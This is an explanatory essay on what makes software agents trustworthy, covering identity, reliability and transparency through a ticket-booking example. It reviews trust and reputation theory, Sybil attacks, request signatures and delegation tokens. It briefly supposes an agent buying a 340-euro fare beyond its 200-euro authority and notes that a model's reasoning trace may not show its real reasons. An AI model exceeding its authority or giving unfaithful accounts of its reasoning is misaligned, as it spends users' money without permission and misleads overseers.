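# Identity, reliability and transparency as conditions for trust in software agents

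## Software agents and the three conditions for trusting them

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and taking actions with limited supervision. Most agents today combine a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. They write code, answer customers and buy things. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

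Handing a task to a software agent saves work only if nobody has to watch every step, so users need some other reason to trust it. Identity concerns whether the agent is what it claims to be, reliability concerns whether it performs the task consistently, and transparency concerns whether people can inspect its workings. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, an agent that is completely open to inspection may still be bad at booking flights, while a reliable one may be working for someone other than the user.

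### The parties to a ticket purchase

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday, with a checked bag, for less than 200 euros. She gives the job to an agent, which opens an airline's site, compares flights, fills in her details and pays.

The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The developer built the model or the agent product, though these may come from two different companies. The operator configured the agent and put it to work. This might be a travel start-up that rents a model, writes its instructions and offers the result to customers. The airline is a third party because it has to deal with an agent it did not deploy.

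One party can hold two roles. A traveller who installs an agent on her own laptop and directs it to the airline's site is both operator and principal. If the airline puts a chatbot on its own site, the airline is both operator and principal, and the traveller is the third party, even if the chatbot sounds like her assistant.

According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), four companies announced on 12 November that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight. Booked AI's agent fetched live offers from a large airline through the distribution firm Travelport, and the traveller approved a specific booking at a specific price. Mastercard then supplied a token, a stand-in for the card number, while the card details stayed in a vault belonging to the firm Basis Theory and never reached the agent. Any mismatch between the transaction and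 the traveller's approval would have stopped the payment, and a further purchase would have needed a fresh approval. The purchase, which the companies called a demonstration, shows that this process can work once. The companies did not disclose the airline or the fare.

A day earlier, by contrast, United Airlines had barred unauthorized third-party agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing accounts, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The airline objected that such agents need a customer's personal information and payment credentials. Campbell (2026) reported in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that United also thinks the practice may break US Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules. The difficulty for the airline is that a program that logs in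 with a customer's password looks much like the customer.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean a feeling, an act or a quality of the thing trusted. The standard account of how these differ for machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviews research from psychology, sociology and the study of organisations. It defines reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Her beliefs shape this attitude, which in turn shapes her intention to rely on the agent. Whether she acts on that intention depends on circumstances such as her workload, the time available and her confidence in her own skill. A traveller may trust her software agent and still book by hand because explaining her preferences would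 take longer, while another may use an agent he distrusts because the airline's phone line has closed for the night.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of an agent that make relying on it sensible, whether or not anyone does. Detweiler and Broekens, in *Trust in Online Technology*, also separate trust from reliance, since people can rely on something without trusting it, but they define trustworthiness by how the truster perceives the agent. That definition makes it hard to say when people trust an agent more or less than they should.

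Their own experiment illustrates the problem. They asked people to let a fictitious software agent invest money, and varied whether a verified source or the software itself vouched for its past results, and whether users could undo their choice. Neither change detectably affected trust. Trust did correlate with how able people thought the software was (0.61). Only 26 people finished, spread over four conditions, and more than half spent under a minute on the main screen, so the null result is weak. But the correlation relates one perception to another, so an investor could not use even a large amount of such data to judge whether the agent was any good.

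Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and a system's actual capability. Overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, leads people to misuse it. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", leads people to reject capable systems, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Since reliance is the part that others can observe, calibrated trust in practice means relying on an agent more when it performs well and less when it performs poorly.

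Trust can match an agent's average capability and still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See add resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to particular functions and particular moments. Suppose an agent books simple return flights almost perfectly but botches a third of multi-city trips. A traveller with one overall impression will overtrust it on multi-city trips and undertrust it on simple ones. Specificity in time also matters, because if the operator changes the product's underlying model, the traveller's earlier experience was with a different agent.

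Lee and See sort the evidence on which trust should rest into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance corresponds closely to reliability, and process to one part of transparency. Purpose is harder to match to a single condition. Automation has no intentions, so Lee and See trace purpose to the designers. But a ticket agent also has an operator, who may earn a commission on certain fares, so the designers' intentions are no longer enough to determine whose interests the agent serves, which is a question of identity.

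Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based on the other party's motives survives better than trust based on good performance alone. The evidence on motives comes from research on close personal relationships, so it may not apply to ticket agents, and they warn about extrapolating from trust in people.

### Four questions about identity

"Who is this?" is too broad a question to ask of an agent. An airline might want to know whether it is dealing with an AI or a person, which model is running, who operates the agent, or whom the agent acts for and with what authority.

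The three conditions are independent of one another. An operator can truthfully tell its customers that they are talking to an AI but serve them a cheaper model than the one it named, a practice known as model substitution. A fraudster can also operate the correct model. Even when the traveller is a real customer and the operator is honest, an agent can exceed its authority, for example by buying a 340-euro fare when it has permission to spend 200 euros.

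Different safeguards check different things, so it helps to identify what each one covers. The Mastercard procedure ties a payment to what the traveller approved. On paper, it handles authority well, but it doesn't establish which model picked the flight or whether a better fare was available. Signed requests let a site verify who sent an agent, which identifies the operator and sometimes the principal.

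### Reliability as repeatable performance

Reliability means repeatable performance under ordinary variation. For the ticket agent, this includes a request worded slightly differently, a new layout on the airline's site, a slow server, or a seat that sells out between search and payment. It also includes the model's own randomness, since many language models give different outputs to identical inputs. It does not include deliberate attacks.

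A single success rate does not show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents may both complete 90% of bookings, one failing at random and the other failing every time a passenger has a hyphen in her name. A traveller who knows about the hyphen fault can work around it. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that fails on every attempt is also consistent. The reliability a task requires depends on how serious a mistake would be. A non-refundable ticket to the wrong Portland is a more serious mistake than a bad seat, so an agent needs to be more reliable to buy tickets than to choose seats.

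### Openness about what, exactly

Transparency covers openness about the agent's nature, about its actions and reasoning, and about how its makers built and tested it.

Openness about an agent's nature overlaps with identity but is distinct from it. Whether a caller is an AI is a matter of identity, while AI disclosure means that the agent or its operator tells people it is one. Openness about actions and reasoning lets someone reconstruct a particular purchase. A record of actions lists the pages opened, forms submitted and sums paid, while a reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. It is easier to confirm from the airline's server that someone submitted a form than to confirm from outside the model that the trace gives the real reason for choosing the 6 a.m. flight. Openness about building and testing concerns the product as a whole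 and usually takes the form of a system card, a developer's published report on how it tested a model or agent and what it found.

The design psychologist Donald Norman asked for much of this before such agents existed. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997), he wanted users to be able to find out what an agent had done for them, trace the sequence of acts and undo any they thought unwarranted. He also wanted agents to get explicit permission before taking any expensive action. He expected people to tire of complete reports once they trusted an agent but still want them available, just as people keep the right to check their bank records even though they seldom find an error. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build all this.

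### From mail sorters to language models

Trust has been a concern since the first agent products appeared. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built interface agents, programs that learn to help one user with one application. In a 1994 article on them, summarised in the Brandeis University lecture notes *Agents*, she described two problems. The first, competence, is how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when and how to help. The second, trust, is how to make users comfortable delegating to it.

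Her answer to both was apprenticeship. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described a mail agent and a calendar agent that stored each situation they observed along with what the user did in it. Faced with a new meeting invitation, the calendar agent looked up the N most similar past situations, predicted an action from them and computed its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

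Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest past case that supports the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close cases that support it. d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for other actions, and n is the total number of close cases. Suppose the agent consults five cases, all close. Four are acceptances, the nearest at distance 0.2, and one is a refusal at distance 0.6. Confidence is then 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.92. The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent made a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and logged the action for a report. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, this agent would suggest accepting the meeting and wait for the user's answer. Users could set higher thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse.

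The number measures agreement among past examples, so 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance of being right. Still, the agent could justify a suggestion by pointing to the similar past cases that had actually produced it, an advantage that later systems lost.

Maes and Kozierok thought it unwise to give users a sophisticated, autonomous agent from the start, because they need time to form a picture of how it makes decisions. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes told an interviewer in 1995, in a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions. That year, in *Intelligent Software*, Maes also predicted agents with authority to shop for their owners, and asked whether users should be held responsible for what their agents do.

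Few agents of the time worked well enough for trust in them to become a practical question. *Interface agents*, Middleton's 2001 survey of the field, lists building trust among the unsolved problems. It covers Sardine, which negotiated with travel agents for airline tickets. It also covers a calendar manager that predicted its user's meetings with an average accuracy of 47%, too low for automation, and a product called Open Sesame!, whose users followed 2 of its 129 suggestions. Around 2002, when the researcher Andrew Patrick wrote about building trustworthy agents, hardly any agents did critical or high-risk work.

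An agent built on a language model has broad abilities and converses fluently from the start, without the apprenticeship Maes had counted on. Norman had warned about the likely effect, which is that people tend to assume a system understands spoken words if it recognises them. *Justified Trust As a Function of Competence and Alignment*, a 2024 conference paper on AI assistants, keeps competence from Maes and adds alignment, which is roughly the match between what an assistant pursues and what it ought to pursue.

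Identity has also become more important. Maes's agents worked inside their owner's mail and calendar programs, where nobody needed to ask whose they were. When an agent uses an airline's site, the airline doesn't already know whom it belongs to.

### What each party can check

The traveller can check the result by reading the ticket, comparing the price with what she approved and looking up the company that sold her the service. She cannot see which model did the work. She also cannot learn much about reliability from her own trips, because even a year of bookings without errors is weak evidence. An agent that ruins one booking in twenty, independently each time, will still get through ten in a row about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

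The airline sees many more transactions, and could compare error rates across agents if it could tell their traffic apart. To do that, it needs some proof of who operates each agent and what the traveller authorised. Without that proof, it has to guess or, like United, refuse. Its records cover what the agent did on its site but not the instructions behind the purchase, so it cannot know that the passenger wanted the other Portland.

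The developer is best placed to judge the agent's reliability and inner workings, because it can run the same booking a thousand times, read the reasoning traces and examine the model's training. It also knows which model it shipped, although an operator may since have given the model new instructions or replaced it. But the developer also sells the product, and most of what the traveller and the airline know about its tests is what it chooses to publish.

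## What theory says about identity, reputation and trust

A traveller who cannot inspect how a software ticket agent works has to judge it by its past work and by what other customers report. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have tried to turn this evidence into a number that a program can compute and act on. Economists and security researchers have studied how people distort the evidence by abandoning an identity with a bad reputation or inventing identities with good ones. Some philosophers object that software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, however good its record.

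### Turning past dealings into a number

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, wanted to give programs a rule for deciding whether to cooperate with one another. In his notation x is the party deciding, y is the party x might rely on, and α is the situation, for example booking Friday's flight to Oslo. The trust x places in y for that situation is

Tₓ(y, α) = Uₓ(α) × Iₓ(α) × T̂ₓ(y)

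Uₓ(α) is the utility x expects from the situation, on a scale from −1 to +1. Iₓ(α) is its importance to x, from 0 to 1. Marsh kept these separate because they can differ. For example, a win at dice in Las Vegas would have enormous utility, but the game has little importance because nobody can rationally expect to win. T̂ₓ(y) is x's general estimate of y, based on earlier dealings with y in similar situations. It ranges from −1 (complete distrust) to just below +1. Marsh excluded +1 because he thought absolute trust involves no weighing of evidence and therefore isn't trust.

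Suppose three earlier trips left the traveller with trust values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Marsh's realist uses the mean, 0.7, as T̂, while an optimist uses the highest value and a pessimist the lowest. If the Oslo trip has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, the realist's trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.28. She delegates the booking if this exceeds a threshold, which Marsh computes by dividing perceived risk by the sum of perceived competence and T̂, then multiplying by importance. With a risk of 0.5 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is 0.18, so she delegates. If the ticket is non-refundable and the risk rises to 0.9, the threshold becomes 0.32 and she books it herself. A pessimist with the same history books it herself even at the lower risk, because her trust is 0.16 and her threshold is 0.23.

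Marsh listed several faults in his formula. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so x can have positive trust in a party it distrusts, in a situation that would harm it. If importance is zero, trust and threshold are both zero, and by Marsh's account the program then always cooperates. He offered the formula as something precise enough to argue about. His test programs, which played simple cooperation games against each other, showed that software can make decisions this way, but they could not show that the numbers match anyone's actual trust. The formula also gives no guidance on whether a trip to Oslo should have an importance of 0.5 or 0.6.

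A new customer has no earlier trips to average, so must rely on reports from others. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) surveys models that use such reports. It treats trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, even when it could gain by doing otherwise. The simplest reputation model it describes is eBay's, which adds up ratings of +1 and −1. The total is too high when unhappy buyers leave no rating. A more elaborate model called REGRET scores each aspect of a deal separately, so a buyer can give −0.5 for the delivery date and +1 for the price. It then takes a weighted sum of the buyer's own impressions and other people's, giving older ratings less weight. REGRET also allows for differences in what raters want, since one customer may call a travel agent good because it finds low prices and another because it gets good seats.

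Reports can also be false, since a seller may gain by disparaging a competitor. Some models estimate from experience how likely each witness is to lie, but Ramchurn and colleagues note that this approach fails when there are too few witnesses to have met most of the liars. Another scheme pays for a report only if it agrees with the next report on the same seller. Honest reporting is then profitable as long as most people report honestly, but not if most of them lie or collude.

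### A track record needs a stable name

All of these calculations link events to a name. Marsh's formula requires x to have met y before and to remember the meeting. Ramchurn and colleagues likewise note that the models they survey work only if the participants can recognise one another. Recognising a software agent's name is not enough, because the operator can replace the program behind it.

Suppose a ticket agent has completed 300 bookings without a failure. If each booking independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of no failures in 300 bookings would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it lower still. The agent's failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence, provided that the next booking resembles the first 300.

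Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator has since replaced the model with one that fails 20% of the time. If the old model fails at its worst plausible rate of 1%, the expected failure rate for the next booking is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. Even if the old model never failed, the expected rate would be 2%. Another thousand clean bookings by the old model would help little, because most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about which model is running.

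Ten new successes would cut the probability of a replacement from 10% to just over 1%, because the weaker model would complete ten bookings in a row only about 11% of the time. But this assumes a single, complete switch. An operator that used the cheaper model only during its busiest hours could pass the ten-booking check at a quieter time. The 10% is also an invented figure, and auditors have to test outputs to estimate how often operators actually substitute models.

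### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

An operator can also keep the program and change its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how this affects cooperation among strangers online, where a new identity may take only a few keystrokes to create. If everybody treats newcomers well, a seller can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer. The usual protection is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse terms until they have built up a record.

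Suppose an operator gains 50 euros by cheating a customer, and each trade as a newcomer costs it 5 euros in discounts it would not have to give under an established name. If newcomers have to make twelve such trades, starting again costs 60 euros, so the operator loses 10 euros by cheating and returning under a new name. If they have to make only eight, starting again costs 40 euros and the operator gains 10 euros each time. The longer probation deters cheating, but it also costs every honest newcomer 60 euros.

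Friedman and Resnick prove that no convention that spares honest newcomers can do much better. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and in each round a fraction α leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

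When names are permanent, punishing whoever cheated in the previous round is enough to keep everybody cooperating. When players can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by returning under a new one. The group could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everybody. When Friedman and Resnick allow for such accidents, the best convention is for established players to cheat newcomers just often enough to cancel the gain from cheating and re-entering. If accidents are rare and a share α of the population turns over each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. At 10% turnover, established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings and the average payoff is about 0.95. At 25% turnover the payoff is about 0.86, so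 the loss is modest in a settled market but larger where new agents appear all the time.

This explains a tension in an earlier list of requirements for reputation systems, which Ramchurn and colleagues reproduce. Pattie Maes, who built the calendar agent described above, drew up the list with Giorgos Zacharia. They wanted it to be hard to change identity, and they didn't want newcomers to start with a low reputation. Yet their system, SPORAS, gave newcomers a low reputation, because otherwise anyone with a bad reputation would re-register.

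Charging for names would let a market treat newcomers well. But according to Friedman and Resnick, a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out a poor but honest participant. A large travel company could easily afford a fee that would stop a student from running a home-made agent.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person in each market, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The paper compares the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals the new pseudonym inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the unseen letter inside. Other participants can then judge the pseudonym by its record without knowing who owns it. For people, this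 is an attractive compromise between privacy and accountability. It is harder to apply to software agents, because one company may run ten thousand copies of an agent, and its owners can register another company.

### Many names at once

A seller can escape a bad record by taking a new name, or manufacture a good one by using many names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives that name to one party forging multiple identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store or process data for one another and keep copies on several machines in case one is hostile. The copies give no protection if one attacker controls all of those machines. Ratings have the same weakness, because forty good reviews of a ticket agent are weak evidence of its quality if its operator wrote them all.

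A participant with no authority to consult can either test identities itself or accept the word of others. A test has to involve a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two heavy computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants. The tests also have to run simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to pass as any number of identities, one after another.

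Relying on others' word adds a further weakness. If three accepted identities must vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest participants do not coordinate the timing of their checks, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of three. With 1,000 honest participants, that yields 333 false identities.

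Douceur's proofs use a model that favours the defenders, in which every message reaches every honest participant and nobody can flood the network. He concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their checks across the whole system. Neither condition is plausible for software agents. A company with a data centre has far more computing power than a traveller with a laptop, and starting another copy of an agent costs almost nothing.

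A central authority still has to make sure that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing so. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) instead proposes using the social networks of users as a defence. For software agents, this defence would have to draw on the social ties of the people behind them, because a newly started agent has none.

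### When customers cannot see quality

A stable name helps only if customers can eventually tell good work from bad. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was the used-car market, where Americans call bad cars "lemons".

The argument carries over to ticket agents. Suppose a good agent costs its operator 8 euros per booking and a poor one costs 2, while customers would pay up to 10 euros per booking for a good agent and 3 for a poor one. If half of the agents are good and customers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value of a booking, 6.50 euros. The operators of good agents cannot cover their costs, so they leave. Customers then realise that only poor agents remain and pay at most 3 euros. Both sides would have been better off trading good bookings at 9 euros, but no operator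 can prove that its agent is worth that price. Good agents survive here only if they make up more than about 71% of the market.

By the same reasoning, an honest operator has a motive to cheat. If it charges for an expensive model and customers cannot tell when it substitutes a cheaper one, every substitution adds to its profit, and competitors who do not substitute have higher costs.

How far the argument applies depends on the kind of fault. Customers can see the wrong city on a ticket, so they can complain and warn others, but they won't know that a fare was 40 euros above the cheapest one available unless they repeat the search. Disclosing what the agent did, for example by listing the fares it compared, makes this hidden part of its quality visible. A refund guarantee can also help customers tell good agents from poor ones, because it costs an operator more if its agent makes more mistakes.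 But the guarantee is worthless if the operator can vanish. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that supplies low-quality goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and rejoins later with a clean record.

They also discuss "Goodwill Hunting", a marketplace mechanism by Chrysanthos Dellarocas designed to make sellers describe their goods honestly. Buyers get rebates for reporting the quality they received, and the marketplace lowers the advertised quality of future goods from any seller with poor reports. The analysis assumes that each seller is the only one offering its product and that each buyer deals with a seller only once, so it doesn't apply to most travel bookings.

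### What the models assume

A good record can be informative because it indicates skill, as in the example of the 300 bookings, or because the wish to preserve it motivates good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick state that they study only motivation. Their model applies to an operator who might defraud customers, but not to an agent that confuses two cities called Portland, since the prospect of paying dues will not correct that kind of mistake.

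Deterrence also requires that whoever decides to cheat suffers when the reputation falls. A human seller does, but when a language model buys the wrong ticket, it is the operator that loses customers. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how operators and developers will behave than what a model will do during a particular booking. It also assumes that operators have future business to protect. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model do not know when they will leave, but an operator that plans to close next month has no reason to fear being distrusted as a newcomer again.

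The models also assume better information than agents have in practice. Friedman and Resnick assume an accurate public history of every encounter and leave aside whether reports are reliable. Ramchurn and colleagues complain that most results on how cooperation develops come from simulations in which participants know all the payoffs and every encounter counts as either cooperation or betrayal. A real booking can fall in between, as when an agent books the right flight but the wrong seat.

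The conditions under which an agent earned its record also matter. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that if a market's rules prevent lying, honest behaviour there gives no assurance of honesty elsewhere. For example, if an agent makes 300 correct purchases through a payment system that blocks anything above the approved price, its record is weak evidence of how it would behave with an unrestricted credit card.

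Within these limits, the theory identifies which quantities matter and how they combine, but their values for any real agent have to come from observation. This includes running the same task repeatedly to find out how consistent the agent is.

### Whether software can be trusted at all

So far "trust" has meant an expectation about performance. The philosopher Annette Baier used the word more narrowly, to mean relying on someone's goodwill towards us. We may feel betrayed when someone we trust in this sense fails us, whereas we are disappointed when something we merely relied on fails.

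Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He separates three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will perform, whatever their motives. On the affective account, which he draws from Baier and Karen Jones, they must also act out of goodwill and be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. On the normative account, they are committed to doing what they ought to do, and we can blame them if they do not. Ryan holds that AI fits only the rational account, because it feels nothing for its users and cannot bear responsibility, and he denies that this account describes trust at all.

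Ryan's best example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and so rely on him, but it would be odd for them to say they trust him. Ryan also discusses Herman Tavani's imagined robot chauffeur, which refuses to run a red light even though a passenger urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani concedes that the robot disappoints its owner but does not betray him.

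Ryan's argument depends heavily on the definition of trust. If trust requires a motive of the right kind, software without motives cannot be trusted in that sense. But someone who defines trust as an expectation under risk can accept all of Ryan's observations about AI and still speak of trusting it. Software can also still be trustworthy, in the sense of having the properties that make reliance sensible, though Ryan would call this reliability.

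Ryan's practical objection is harder to dismiss. An expert group advising the European Commission had said that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan fears that this lets companies shift blame onto their products. A car manufacturer, he writes, should not be able to deny responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decision. He accepts that we can trust the people behind a system, and perhaps the company. An eBay user, for example, relies on the site's algorithms and trusts eBay to deal with fraud.

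On Ryan's view, then, reliability is the only one of the three conditions that the software can satisfy by itself. Identity matters because the traveller needs to know which operator or developer is responsible. If the operator were untraceable, she could still rely on an excellent agent, but she would have nobody to trust. Transparency matters because it lets her find out what the operator or developer did.

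Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone start from the act of delegation and reach a different result. According to the summary of their theory in *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999), a person who trusts another party to achieve her goal believes that it is competent, that it will do the task, and that she needs it or at least does better by using it. If the party has intentions of its own, she must also believe that it is willing, will persist and has confidence in its own ability. Trust includes the decision to pursue the goal through that party, so it always involves a bet.

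The list does not include goodwill. Believing that an object will do a task means believing that it is available and effective, so a traveller can trust a ticket machine. A language-model agent falls between a machine and a person. The traveller need not believe that it cares about her, but she must expect it to keep to the 200-euro limit after the airline's site has offered it three upgrades. For Lee and See, she can trust the agent and still book by hand. Castelfranchi and Falcone use "trust" more broadly, to include the decision to rely on the agent, so on their account her trust would be incomplete.

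When Castelfranchi and Falcone presented the theory at a workshop, the main objection was that people do not trust those they delegate to, and want the protection of a contract instead. The two replied that a contract brings in a third party. The customer then trusts an authority to monitor and punish, and expects the other side to perform out of either honesty or fear of that authority. Much online commerce works this way, since a buyer may know nothing about a shop but expect the card company to reverse a fraudulent charge. Ryan's example of the employer would also count as trust on this view, because the staff rely on the courts to hold him to his obligations.

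In this theory, reliability supports the beliefs about competence and persistence. Identity connects those beliefs to the right agent and gives the authority someone to punish. Transparency provides evidence about what the agent will do, which its past results may not show if the task is new. Ramchurn and colleagues criticise the theory for being modelled on human psychology and for lacking the firmer basis that payoff calculations provide. The theory specifies what a traveller must believe, but not how she can arrive at a justified degree of belief.

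In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that a user trusts an AI system if she believes it will uphold a particular contract and accepts that she could be harmed if it does not. The contract may be a written agreement or an unstated expectation, and it holds for a given context. For the ticket agent, it might include buying the right flight, spending less than 200 euros and telling the airline that it is an AI. The user can trust the agent to keep one of these terms and not another.

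Their discussion of accuracy shows why this is useful. Suppose a system gives the right answer only half of the time. If an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, a user can depend on it for the first group, although its overall accuracy has not changed. They argue that she needs a way to tell the correct cases from the incorrect ones. The agent with the hyphen fault is an example.

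The agent's reliability is then how consistently it keeps each term of the contract. Identity can itself be a term, for instance that the operator will run the model it named. It also determines who is obliged to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, which partly answers Ryan's worry about blame. They do not settle how a developer and a separate operator should divide that obligation when a ticket is wrong.

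In their account, warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic, and transparency matters for the intrinsic kind. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as a record of correct bookings, while intrinsic trust comes from its observable reasoning. Seeing that reasoning could give a traveller grounds for confidence in a kind of trip the agent has never booked before. This works only if the reasoning she sees is what produced the choice, as it was with Maes's calendar agent. A language model's reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its choice.

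## Credentials that show who sent an agent and what it may do

An airline can hold a bad booking against an agent's operator only if it recognises that operator's agent when the agent returns. Sites mostly identify agents by the User-Agent string, a line of text a program sends to identify itself, and by the IP address, the network address a request comes from. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* why neither is good enough. Anyone can copy another program's User-Agent string. The IP addresses of rented servers belong to the cloud company, and an operator that takes one over may inherit the previous user's reputation. An operator could agree on a secret password with a few sites, but not with every site on the web.

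### How an agent signs a web request

Meunier, who works for the network company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose digital signatures instead. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes a check against the public one. The proposal builds on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web messages from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose a travel start-up's ticket agent searches an airline's site for flights to Oslo:

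1. The start-up has already published its public key in a small file at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. The agent writes its request and chooses which parts the signature will cover. These must include the airline's domain and the address of the start-up's key file. The agent adds the signature's creation and expiry times and a short code that identifies the key.
3. The agent signs all this with the private key and sends the request with the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the key file.
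4. The airline's site fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the code.
5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it attributes the request to that address and applies its policy for it, such as a limit on searches per minute.

The site has to look up the address and the key together. If it looked up the key alone, a dishonest operator could sign with its own key while giving a competitor's address, and the site would blame the competitor. The competitor could not notice, because the site would never fetch the competitor's key file.

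A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major themselves say that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature also doesn't prove that the signer sent this particular request. The minimum signature covers the airline's domain but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who obtains a signed request can therefore reuse its signature for a different request to the same airline until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can reduce the danger by also signing the page address and a code computed from the form's contents. The minimum signature is probably enough for reading a timetable, but when an agent buys a ticket, the passenger's name and the fare in the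 form most need protection.

Patton (2025), also of Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP working group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism was too weak for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would be invalid on any other connection. This causes a problem for the many sites that use proxies, which receive requests on their behalf and forward them over a new connection. Meunier and Major's signatures remain valid when forwarded because they depend only on the request.

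Stolen keys are another weakness. The start-up can delete a stolen key from its file, but sites that have saved a copy of the file will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it. With the setting in Meunier and Major's example file, that could take a day.

### An address is not an owner

Signatures give an operator a stable name. The start-up can replace its keys regularly without losing its record, because the record is tied to the address of the key file. But it can abandon an address with a bad record and register another, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Since a new domain costs little, these names are the cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick analysed, and sites still have reason to treat newcomers less favourably until they have built a good record.

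The protocol also does not detect agents that do not sign their requests. An unsigned request may come from a person, an old program or an agent posing as a person, and the site cannot distinguish between them. United Airlines could therefore use signatures to admit agents it knows, but not to detect an unsigned agent using a customer's password.

### Passing on part of an authority

To find out what an agent may do, the airline needs a delegation token, a signed grant of limited powers. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a traveller in Los Angeles who asks a coordinating agent, Atlas, to plan a trip to Paris for two on a budget of $5,000. She signs a token that sets these terms and lets Atlas delegate parts of the job. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a narrower token to search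 for flights and hold seats, with a budget of $1,500. Other agents get tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport. None of these agents can pay yet. Once the traveller approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes their tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of specific amounts.

When Skyway contacts a booking service, it presents the chain of grants from the traveller to Atlas and from Atlas to Skyway. The service checks the signatures and confirms that Atlas did not grant more than it had received. The service can also ask Skyway to sign a random string. Signing it requires the private key of the agent named in the token, so a thief with only a copy of the token could not do it.

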